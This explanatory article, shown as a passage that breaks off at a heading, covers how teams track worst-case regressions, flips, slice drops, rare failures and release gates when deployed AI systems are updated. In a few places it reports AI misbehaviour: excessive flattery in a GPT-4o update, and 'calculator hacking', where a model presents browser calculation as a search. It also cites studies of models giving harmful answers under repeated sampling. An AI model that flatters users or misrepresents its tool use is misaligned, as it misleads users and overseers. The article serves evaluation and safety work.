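# Tracking worst-case regressions alongside average performance in deployed AI systems

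## What changes in a deployed AI system, and why one score is not enough

A deployed AI system is one that people already use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a model that predicts which hospital patients will have to return. Developers keep changing these systems after launch. Before releasing a change, they usually give the current version (the baseline) and its proposed replacement (the candidate) the same test items and compare the percentage each gets right. A regression is a loss of quality on some input, task or group of users after a change. It can happen even when the percentage rises, because the percentage shows how many answers were right but not which ones. Tracking worst-case regressions means looking for the largest or most harmful loss that a change causes on anything the team measures, and reporting it next to the average.

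### The parts that can change

The core of the system is the model, a large set of numerical weights that turns input text into output text. Further training changes these weights, often without changing the product's name. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Users interact with a model's weights combined with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its coding assistant Claude Code that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. One test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and Anthropic removed the line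 after four days.

Many systems also give the model tools, such as a web search or a file editor. The model receives a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool, so rewording a description can change which tool it calls. *Measuring what matters*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes the automated pipeline GitHub uses to test its own tool server. A model that works through a task in many steps also needs a program, called a harness, to pass in the inputs and carry out the tool calls. The model and harness together are called an agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, recommends testing the two together.

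Serving software runs the weights on chips and picks each next piece of text from the probabilities the model computes. In August 2025, a faulty setting on one type of chip put Thai or Chinese characters into some replies to English prompts, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains. The weights had not changed. Developers also make deliberate changes at this level, such as compressing models to serve them more cheaply. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression mostly changed accuracy by 2% or less, while 5% or more of the answers could flip between right and wrong.

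Finally, the product's defaults can change. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers, from high to medium because some users were waiting too long. Users could switch back, but most stayed on the default, and after complaints the company reversed the change in April. Defaults also determine which model a person gets. OpenAI's update of 29 October 2026 to a model called GPT-6 Luna went to free users and subscribers on the cheap Go plan, while Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their allowance of GPT-6, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). ChatGPT can therefore get worse for some customers in a given week and not for others.

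### A gain of 30 items, taken apart

Take a test of 1,000 items. The baseline gets 800 right and the candidate 830, a gain of 3 percentage points. Call an item a positive flip if the baseline gets it wrong and the candidate gets it right, and a negative flip if it goes the other way. One possible breakdown has 80 positive flips and 50 negative ones:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
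| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline right | 750 | 50 (negative flips) | 800 |
| Baseline wrong | 80 (positive flips) | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The two scores determine only the difference between positive and negative flips, which is 80 − 50 = 30. A candidate with 30 positive flips and no negative ones would also score 830. So would a candidate with 200 positive and 170 negative flips, the most these totals allow, even though it would have fixed every old error and broken more than a fifth of what used to work. To tell these candidates apart, evaluators need to keep both versions' results for each item.

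The negative flip rate here is 5% of all 1,000 items, or 6.25% of the 800 that the baseline got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) use the second denominator in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied six updates of openly available models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points, and still found items that went from right to wrong. In an example they picked out afterwards, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey.

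Nobody has reason to notice the 750 answers that stayed right. The 120 that stayed wrong are familiar failures, which regular users have learned to avoid and newcomers run into. The 80 that were fixed please people who retry something they had given up on, and the developer can advertise them. The 50 that became wrong affect people who had come to rely on those answers and may find out late. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has used a 95% accurate system for a year and learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a 98% accurate version whose errors fall on elderly patients, and she continues to trust it on them.

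Users sometimes notice when a model changes and complain publicly. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 in favour of GPT-6.2, TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* collected complaints from people who found the older model better for writing or for security research. Only people annoyed enough to post are represented, so these complaints can't show how common the problems are, but they can help identify tasks worth testing.

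A better model can still get items wrong that the previous version got right. A classifier chooses the answer with the highest score, and on some items the top two scores are close. An update shifts all the scores a little and can put the second answer ahead, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains for image classifiers. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, the usual training objective penalises an error equally whether or not the previous version made it.

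Flips can also be concentrated in one slice, a subset of inputs or users that a team scores separately, such as one language, one type of task or one hardware platform. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items are in Portuguese, the baseline got 80 of them right, and all 50 negative flips but none of the positive ones are in Portuguese. Accuracy in Portuguese drops from 80% to 30%. On the other 900 items it rises from 80% to about 89%, so overall accuracy still rises by 3 points. A slice can be as small as one person. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted updates to individual users and improved the trade-off between accuracy and consistency with the old version by around 20% on average, but by up to 300% for certain users.

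### Average, peak and worst case

An average score is useful to someone with no history with the system, such as a new customer who wants to know how likely a typical task is to come out right, or a developer who wants a single number for ranking candidates. But whether an update is an improvement depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The GPT-6 Luna update was meant to make answers shorter and less flattering, and it made them about 12% shorter. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder version from 27.2 to 22.8. Infobae also reports more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures than in the version from three weeks earlier, though fewer than in the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Factual accuracy therefore improved for people who had been using the August model but got worse for those who started in mid-October.

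Peak capability is what the system can do at its best. It matters when one success in several attempts is enough, as when a programmer with an automatic check asks for ten solutions and keeps whichever passes. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. Developers also need to know the peak for safety reasons, because an attacker can retry too. A system with a weaker average can still be dangerous at its peak. OpenAI, for example, classed the updated Luna as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and kept the previous version's safeguards in place.

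Worst-case regressions matter most to people who have arranged their work around the system. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game where online workers were paired with a simulated AI called Marvin. Marvin judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, and the worker could accept its judgment or use a perfect method that earned nothing. Accepting a correct judgment earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was initially 80% accurate, so a worker who always accepted would break even, and workers could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong (on blue squares, say). Halfway through, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but worse than before if the errors moved to different kinds of objects, because the workers had to learn the pattern again.

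The experiment used a game with a steep penalty, and the system's errors followed a simple rule. A chatbot's errors are much harder to learn, so its users probably have less knowledge of them to lose in an update, but they may take longer to rebuild what they do lose. The experiment does show that an update can make a system more accurate while worsening the results of the people using it. Developers therefore have reason to weigh the 50 negative flips against the 80 gains, even when the average has improved.

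### Capability evals and regression evals

An eval is a test that gives an AI system an input and grades the output. Anthropic separates capability evals from regression evals. Capability evals contain tasks the agent still struggles with, so the pass rate should start low and leave room for improvement. Regression evals contain tasks it already handles. Their pass rate should stay near 100%, so any real drop means something has broken.

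Combining hard and routine tasks into one score can hide regressions on the routine ones. Suppose a baseline system passes 20% of 200 hard tasks and 99% of 800 routine tasks. A candidate replacement passes 40% of the hard tasks but only 96% of the routine ones. The combined score rises from 83.2% to 84.8%, even though failures on routine tasks increase from 8 to 32.

Once a team has launched and tuned an agent, the agent may pass nearly every task in a capability eval, which can then no longer measure improvement. Anthropic recommends letting such an eval "graduate" into the regression suite and running it continuously. The same tasks that tested whether the agent could do something at all then test whether it still does it reliably. Descript, which makes video-editing software, keeps separate suites for the two purposes.

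Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, reasoning that early changes to an agent have large effects. That is too few to catch rare faults reliably, and Anthropic says mature agents may need larger evals. If a change breaks one task in 200, a random sample of 50 tasks will miss it about 78% of the time. A suite built from past failures also covers only faults that somebody has already seen. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for excessive flattery when it released its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which had that fault. A suite can also be lopsided. When Anthropic built web-search evals for Claude, it had to include questions the model should answer without searching, because rewarding only searches could produce a model that searches for nearly everything.

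### The order of a release

Developers usually begin with offline tests, which run on stored items without real users. OpenAI uses them to score mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. GitHub runs more than 4,000 offline tests on its coding assistant Copilot, most of them automatically, and tests all major changes, including those that don't alter the model.

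Next, people who know the product try the candidate. OpenAI's staff call this a "vibe check". According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company's employees and partners compare models side by side in their own work, and specialists in particular programming languages judge the output. Such trials can catch faults nobody wrote a test for. But a few experts won't see many rare inputs, and it is hard to weigh their unease against a good score.

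Safety tests can stop a release. As of May 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Its tests for false statements and deception mainly tracked progress and seldom held up a launch directly, which the company promised to change. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks whether they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and uses red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

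The candidate then goes out in a canary release, which sends it a small share of live traffic so that faults show up before everyone has it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, gives the example of a version that fails 20% of requests. If that version receives 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by only 1 percentage point. The small share protects users, but it also makes the fault nearly invisible on a chart of all traffic, so engineers have to plot the two versions separately.

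An A/B test also splits users between versions, to measure which does better on a chosen outcome. Google regards canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing. *Canary Release* (2014) advises keeping the two separate, because a canary should reveal faults within minutes or hours, while an A/B test can need days of data. This separation seems worth keeping for AI systems. A crashed web request returns an error code, but a fluent wrong answer is recorded as a success, so a short canary will catch crashes and delays but miss most losses of quality. A longer test helps only if it measures the right thing. GitHub once tuned Copilot for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted, then realised that this could favour short, easy suggestions and began also to count the characters that stayed in the finished code. Users may be included in live trials without having chosen to take part. According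 to GitHub's *Evaluation models in auto for individual plans* (2026), Copilot's automatic model selection may give individual subscribers a model under evaluation unless they turn the option off.

After full release the team monitors complaints, usage and errors. Anthropic notes that problems found this way have already reached users, and that live conversations come with no correct answers to check against. If the team finds a serious fault, it can roll the system back to an earlier version. On an ordinary website that can be as simple as rerouting traffic, but OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o fully, and changed the system prompt in the meantime to limit the harm. A rollback also requires keeping an old version ready to run, which takes up hardware. TechRadar reports that OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, partly to free computing capacity. After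 that date, subscribers whose tasks worked only on GPT-5.6 will not be able to switch back to it in ChatGPT.

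## How average, peak and worst-case performance are calculated

In the 1,000-item test, the baseline got 800 items right and the candidate 830, with 80 positive flips and 50 negative ones. Those counts are enough to calculate some measures of a change, but others need more information, such as which slice each item belongs to or how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same task.

### Accuracy and flips

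Mean accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of items, here 0.80 for the baseline and 0.83 for the candidate. Every item counts equally, so the result depends on the mix of items in the test. If all 50 negative flips fall on the 100 Portuguese items, the candidate gets 30% of those right and about 89% of the rest. At a company where a third of the requests are in Portuguese, the same candidate would be right about 69% of the time, 11 points below the baseline.

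*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) calculates the negative flip rate by dividing the negative flips by all items (50/1,000, or 5%), while Sheng and Lu divide by the items the baseline got right (50/800, or 6.25%). The first version relates directly to accuracy, because the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate equals the change in accuracy (8% − 5% = 3 points). The second is more informative when the baseline is weak. If the baseline had got only 200 items right and the update broke 50 of them, the rate would still be 5% of all items, but 25% of the items the baseline got right.

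Some negative flips are due to chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a system can fail an item that it passed a minute earlier. If two identical systems each have an 80% chance of answering any given item correctly, an average of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the items will be negative flips from one to the other. Training also involves chance. Xie and colleagues retrained a small language model, BERT, to recognise paraphrases, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed at 86.03%, yet 4.17% of the items were negative flips. A negative flip rate is therefore hard to interpret until the team has also compared the baseline with itself.

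A third calculation divides the negative flips by all of the candidate's errors. Amazon Science's *Preventing updated NLP models from backsliding on particular tasks* introduces this measure as negative flip impact. Here it is 50/170, so about 29% of the candidate's errors are new. The share can rise even when the system improves. If the developer fixes 100 of the 120 old errors and breaks nothing else, it rises to 50/70, about 71%. It should therefore appear next to the number of negative flips.

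### Slices and tails

A team calculates the worst-slice score by measuring accuracy separately for each slice and taking the lowest result. In the Portuguese example, this score falls from 80% to 30%. But it can also rise while accuracy on another slice drops sharply. Suppose the baseline gets 60% on legal questions and 95% on medical ones, and the candidate gets 62% and 70%. The worst-slice score rises by 2 percentage points, even though medical accuracy drops by 25 points. Teams looking for regressions therefore also need the largest drop, which they find by subtracting the candidate's accuracy from the baseline's in every slice and taking the maximum.

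Research on group robustness makes worst-group accuracy a goal of training as well as a test result. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Group-robust training reduces the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise, over the weights, the maximum over groups of (average loss in the group)

An image classifier may separate water birds from land birds mostly by the background if nearly all the water birds in its training photos are on water. It then does well on average but fails on a gull in a field. Such photos are rare, so correcting these errors barely changes the average loss, but the worst-group loss cannot fall until the classifier handles them. Training to minimize worst-group loss requires someone to define and label the groups first. It also makes no difference if a very large model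 fits every training photo perfectly, because the loss is then zero in all groups even though the model can still fail on new photos.

Small slices produce false alarms. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 90% on every slice, and a team tests it on 50 slices of 20 items each. At least one slice will score 75% or lower by chance about 89% of the time. A low score on a small slice is therefore a reason to test more items of that kind before calling it a regression.

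Expected shortfall, a measure from finance also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average of a stated fraction of results from the bottom, such as the worst 10%. It doesn't require anyone to define slices. It works for graded results or for success rates over repeated attempts, but it fails when each item is marked right or wrong only once. For example, the baseline got 20% of its items wrong and the candidate 17%, so the worst 10% are all zeros for both, and both have an expected shortfall of zero.

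### Repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Over ten attempts, those chances are about 6% and almost 100%. Anthropic recommends pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for agents that customers expect to work every time.

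Pass@k counts a success if any of the k attempts is correct, even when the user can't tell which one. A programmer can find the correct attempt by running automatic tests, but someone with ten conflicting answers to a medical question can't pick out the right one.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If the agent's failures all come from a search tool that is down a quarter of the time, three attempts in quick succession will all succeed or all fail, so pass^3 and pass@3 are both 75%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual reliabilities gave the wrong answer.

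Evaluators usually don't know p and have to estimate from recorded trials. Say an agent has succeeded in 8 of 10. There are 120 ways to choose three of those ten trials, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. In general, with c successes in n trials, the estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Putting 0.8 straight into the formula would give 51%. That shortcut overstates pass^k on average, because cubing exaggerates lucky runs more than unlucky ones.

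### Ten tasks on which the measures disagree

Suppose the baseline succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten tasks. The candidate succeeds 90% of the time on nine of them and 20% on the tenth.

| Measure | Baseline | Candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean success rate | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mean pass^3 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Mean pass@3 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Worst task | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 20% of tasks | 0.80 | 0.55 |
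| Chance of completing all ten tasks in a row | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The candidate scores better on the first two measures and worse on the other four. Mean pass^3 rises the most, even though it sounds like a strict test. On nine tasks, pass^3 rises from 0.512 to 0.729. On the tenth it falls from 0.512 to 0.008, but that task supplies only a tenth of the average, so the drop lowers the mean by at most 0.05. If the candidate never succeeded on the tenth task, mean pass^3 would still round to 0.66. Averaged over tasks, pass^k measures how consistently a system repeats its successes, not how it performs in the worst case. To measure the worst case, a team would have to take the lowest pass^3 of any task, which falls from 0.51 to less than 0.01.

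Mean pass@3 goes down because the baseline already succeeded nearly every time when given three attempts. The improvement on each of the nine tasks therefore adds only 0.007 to that task's pass@3, while the tenth task loses 0.504.

Whether the candidate or the baseline has the better expected shortfall depends on the fraction of tasks included. Over the worst 20% of tasks, the candidate looks much worse than the baseline. Over the worst 70%, the two are equal at 0.80, and at larger fractions the candidate is ahead. A team that chooses the fraction after seeing the results can pick one that favors the system it prefers, so it ought to fix the fraction beforehand.

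The candidate is better for some users and worse for others. People who spend more than a seventh of their requests on the tenth task will see more failures than before, while people who never request that task will see half as many. Anyone who needs all ten tasks to succeed in a row is also worse off, because the success rates multiply and the drop on the tenth task outweighs the gains on the others.

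### Failures that differ in harm

All the measures so far count a misspelled name and a dangerous drug dose equally. To distinguish them, an evaluator can weight each failure by severity, add up the weights and divide by the number of items. Suppose the baseline's 200 errors are all minor, with a weight of 1 each, for a total of 200, or 0.20 per item. Of the candidate's 170 errors, 165 are minor and 5 are serious. If a serious error has a weight of 10, the candidate's total is 215 and the update is worse overall. If the weight is 5, the total is 190 and the update is an improvement. The two versions tie at a weight of 7, and test results can't settle whether a serious error is more than seven times as bad as a minor one. Stating the break-even weight at least lets other people see what the decision depends on.

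A weighted total also treats one failure of weight 1,000 as equal to a thousand failures of weight 1. Pan and colleagues want benchmarks to report tails and severity instead of averages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) give every response a severity score and calculate the probability that the score reaches a chosen threshold. Repeating this for higher and higher thresholds gives a curve that distinguishes many small failures from one enormous one.

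### Failures too rare for the test

A fault that affects 1 request in 100,000 will occur about 100 times in 10 million requests. A test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once (1 − 0.99999^1,000). A team can therefore find no failures in testing and still get reports of serious ones on the day it releases the system.

What does a clean test prove? If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

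(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million requests. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble live use and the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Near-copies of the same prompt add little evidence, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

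Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more trials than ruling one out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size requires about 10 million samples. A team checking whether an update has doubled such a rate would need samples on this scale for both versions.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

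Failures often cluster, and evaluators can exploit this. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They asked small models to answer each version several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. On a problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were on versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

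Their method starts with random versions of a problem, notes which values go with failures, and then draws those values more often. This technique, importance sampling, corrects for the biased selection afterwards by giving each result a weight:

weight = (chance of drawing the input at random) / (chance of drawing it under the new scheme)

If the troublesome inputs make up 1% of the total and the evaluator draws them half the time, each failure found there counts as 1/50 of a failure. In the best case, the method needed about 156 times fewer samples than random testing. It also distinguished between models that looked the same on ordinary tests. Two models with accuracy above 99.9% on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. However, the researchers had to leave out combinations of model and problem where they saw too few failures, which are the cases where a team would most want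 an estimate.

A single prompt can also produce a rare failure if the model answers it often enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several openly available models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

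To avoid sampling on that scale, Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weight the results to estimate the probability for the original model. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which outside customers of a commercial system don't have, and it relies on an automatic judge that makes mistakes.

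Eshra and colleagues' method requires only the model's responses. They begin with random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. They estimate the probability of a severe failure by multiplying the shares that pass each stage. If a tenth pass the first stage, a tenth the second and 30% the third, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. But their prompts were strings of word fragments that a mathematical procedure assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when that other model changed. The researchers warn against reading the results as rates in live use. The method is better suited to comparing two versions of a model on the same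 prompts.

All these shortcuts can miss the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, notes that searches for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest failures, which makes the estimate zero. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to such a zero, because the search didn't sample at random. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building a second, misbehaving one, and devote more of their sampling to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Plain sampling is still hard to replace. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating realistic examples of rare behaviours, no earlier training method beat sampling until enough real examples turned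 up and then training a model on those.

### Forecasting from a small test to live use

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a test hasn't yet produced. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth try, so every request has some probability of producing the bad behaviour. The researchers measure this probability for each request in a small test and extrapolate from the highest values.

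Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in requests. That gives about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. In the paper's notation, a request with probability p has the score ψ = −log(−log p), and the highest scores follow a straight line,

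log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of requests that score above ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, allows three shapes for the tail of a distribution, and the straight line belongs to one of them, the Gumbel.

If n requests have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the forecast chance of at least one failure in live use is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For example, if 10,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

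To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler forecast, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out all the other ways of giving the same information. Forecast errors this large may be tolerable when a developer wants to know whether a failure will ever happen, but they are far too large for telling whether an update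 has doubled its rate.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts more common failures by replaying past conversations. The company takes a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each, and has the candidate model write a new one. An automatic grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their rates serve as the forecast. After release, the company runs the same grader on live traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

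In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as tool behaviour. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live system would have kept the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

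The simulation's forecasts were also compared with a simple baseline, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Over all 20 kinds, the simulation showed no clear advantage, because many rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the baseline in 8. The comparison on these 11 is more useful for tracking regressions, since a forecast of no change will miss every regression.

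Replaying conversations is limited by sample size, like any other sampling method. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Cases that nobody included

A measured worst case is only the worst among the cases tested. Adding cases can lower the worst score or leave it unchanged but never raise it, so a reported worst case is always at least as good as the real one on the things the test measures. If the 1,000-item test had contained no Portuguese, the lowest slice score would have come from another language, and the results would not have shown the drop from 80% to 30%.

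Jones and colleagues' forecasting method assumes that test and live requests come from the same distribution, but attackers who adapt to a new model will break that assumption. Williams and colleagues note that old conversations may never call on a new model's new abilities, in which case even a much larger sample would not reveal the failures those abilities bring. Deliberate attacks can find failures that random sampling would miss, but as Eshra and colleagues point out, an attacker's success doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter the failure.

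Many of the missing cases appear later in complaints and incident reports. Pan and colleagues note that failure records seldom include how much people had used the system. Without that information, a hundred complaints might come from a thousand requests or from ten million. They therefore use such reports to classify the causes of failures and do not calculate rates from them.

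## How thresholds are set, and how automated release gates perform

In the ten-task example, the candidate's mean success rate rose from 0.80 to 0.83, but its success rate on one task fell from 0.80 to 0.20. None of the measures determines whether to release the candidate, so a team also needs a release gate, a rule that turns test results into a decision to release, hold or reject.

### Two ways to be wrong

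A gate can release a candidate that is worse than the baseline (a false release) or stop one that is as good or better (a false block). For a given set of test results, a stricter threshold produces fewer false releases but more false blocks, and reducing both requires more or better data.

Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose the results imply a probability ρ that the candidate is worse. Releasing it then costs, on average, ρ times the cost of a false release, and holding it costs (1 − ρ) times the cost of a false block. Holding is cheaper when

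ρ > cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a false release)

If a false release does nine times as much harm as a false block, the team should hold any candidate with more than a 10% chance of being worse. If the two do equal harm, the limit is 50%. Few teams can quantify the harm from either error, but every threshold implies a ratio between them, and a team can calculate that ratio and judge whether it is defensible.

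### A paired test on flips

When both versions answer the same items, the evidence about which is better lies in the flips. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends McNemar's test for comparing them. The test ignores every item on which the two versions agree. If the update made no overall difference, a flip would be as likely to be positive as negative, like a coin toss, so the test measures how far the split is from even:

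χ² = (|positive flips − negative flips| − 1)² / (positive flips + negative flips)

In the 1,000-item example, with 80 positive and 50 negative flips, the test statistic is 29²/130, or about 6.5. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

An unpaired test can miss the gain. If the team keeps only the two scores, 80% and 83%, and treats them as coming from separate samples of 1,000 items, the gain is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual requirement of 1.96. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate.) A paired test is more sensitive because the 870 items on which the versions agree no longer add noise.

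The same 3-point gain can also be much stronger or weaker evidence of improvement, depending on how many flips produced it. With 30 positive flips and no negative ones, χ² is 28. With 200 positive and 170 negative flips, χ² is 2.3, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

When there are few flips, the formula is inaccurate, so evaluators calculate the coin-toss probability directly. The probability that five flips all go the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. A slice therefore needs at least six flips before its decline can be significant at the 5% level, and if it has exactly six, all of them must be negative.

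McNemar's test compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so a model can improve significantly overall and still have any number of negative flips. Teams can partly address this by running the test on each slice. For the Portuguese items, which had 50 negative flips and no positive ones, χ² is 48, a significant regression.

Flips due to chance don't bias the test, but they can hide a small real change. Running each item several times and comparing success rates reduces this noise. For graded scores, Song recommends another paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

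### "No significant drop" and "shown not to be worse"

Small tests rarely produce significant results, so a rule that blocks a candidate only if it is significantly worse than the baseline can let real regressions through. Suppose a candidate scores 1 percentage point below the baseline, and the result changes on 10% of the items. The table shows what a team would find with tests of three sizes. The interval is the range of true changes that fit the results at the 95% level.

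| Items | Positive flips | Negative flips | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant drop? | Loss of more than 3 points ruled out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 9 | 11 | −5.4 to +3.4 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 90 | 110 | −2.4 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 450 | 550 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

Under the tempting rule, a team with 200 items releases this candidate and a team with 10,000 blocks it. The rule rewards testing less.

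A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the candidate is not unacceptably worse than the baseline. The team chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept, and releases the candidate only if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large or larger. With a margin of 3 points, the candidate fails on 200 items, because the true loss could be as large as 5.4 points, but passes on 2,000 or 10,000. On 10,000 items, it is significantly worse than the baseline but still acceptable, because the loss is smaller than the margin.

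The number of items needed follows from the margin m and the share f of items that flip. For an 80% chance of passing a candidate that is truly as good as the baseline, it is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × f / m²

If 10% of items flip, a 5-point margin takes about 310 items, a 3-point margin about 870 and a 1-point margin about 7,850.

The margin depends on how much harm a given loss would do, so statistics alone can't set it. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) use a default of 3 points in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, but treat the number as a statement of risk that may differ between clients and could differ between slices. Losses within the margin can also add up over successive updates. Ten updates that each lose 2 points would all satisfy a 3-point margin if each test were large enough, but together they would lower the score by 20 points. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well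 as the latest one prevents this.

### Many tests and small slices

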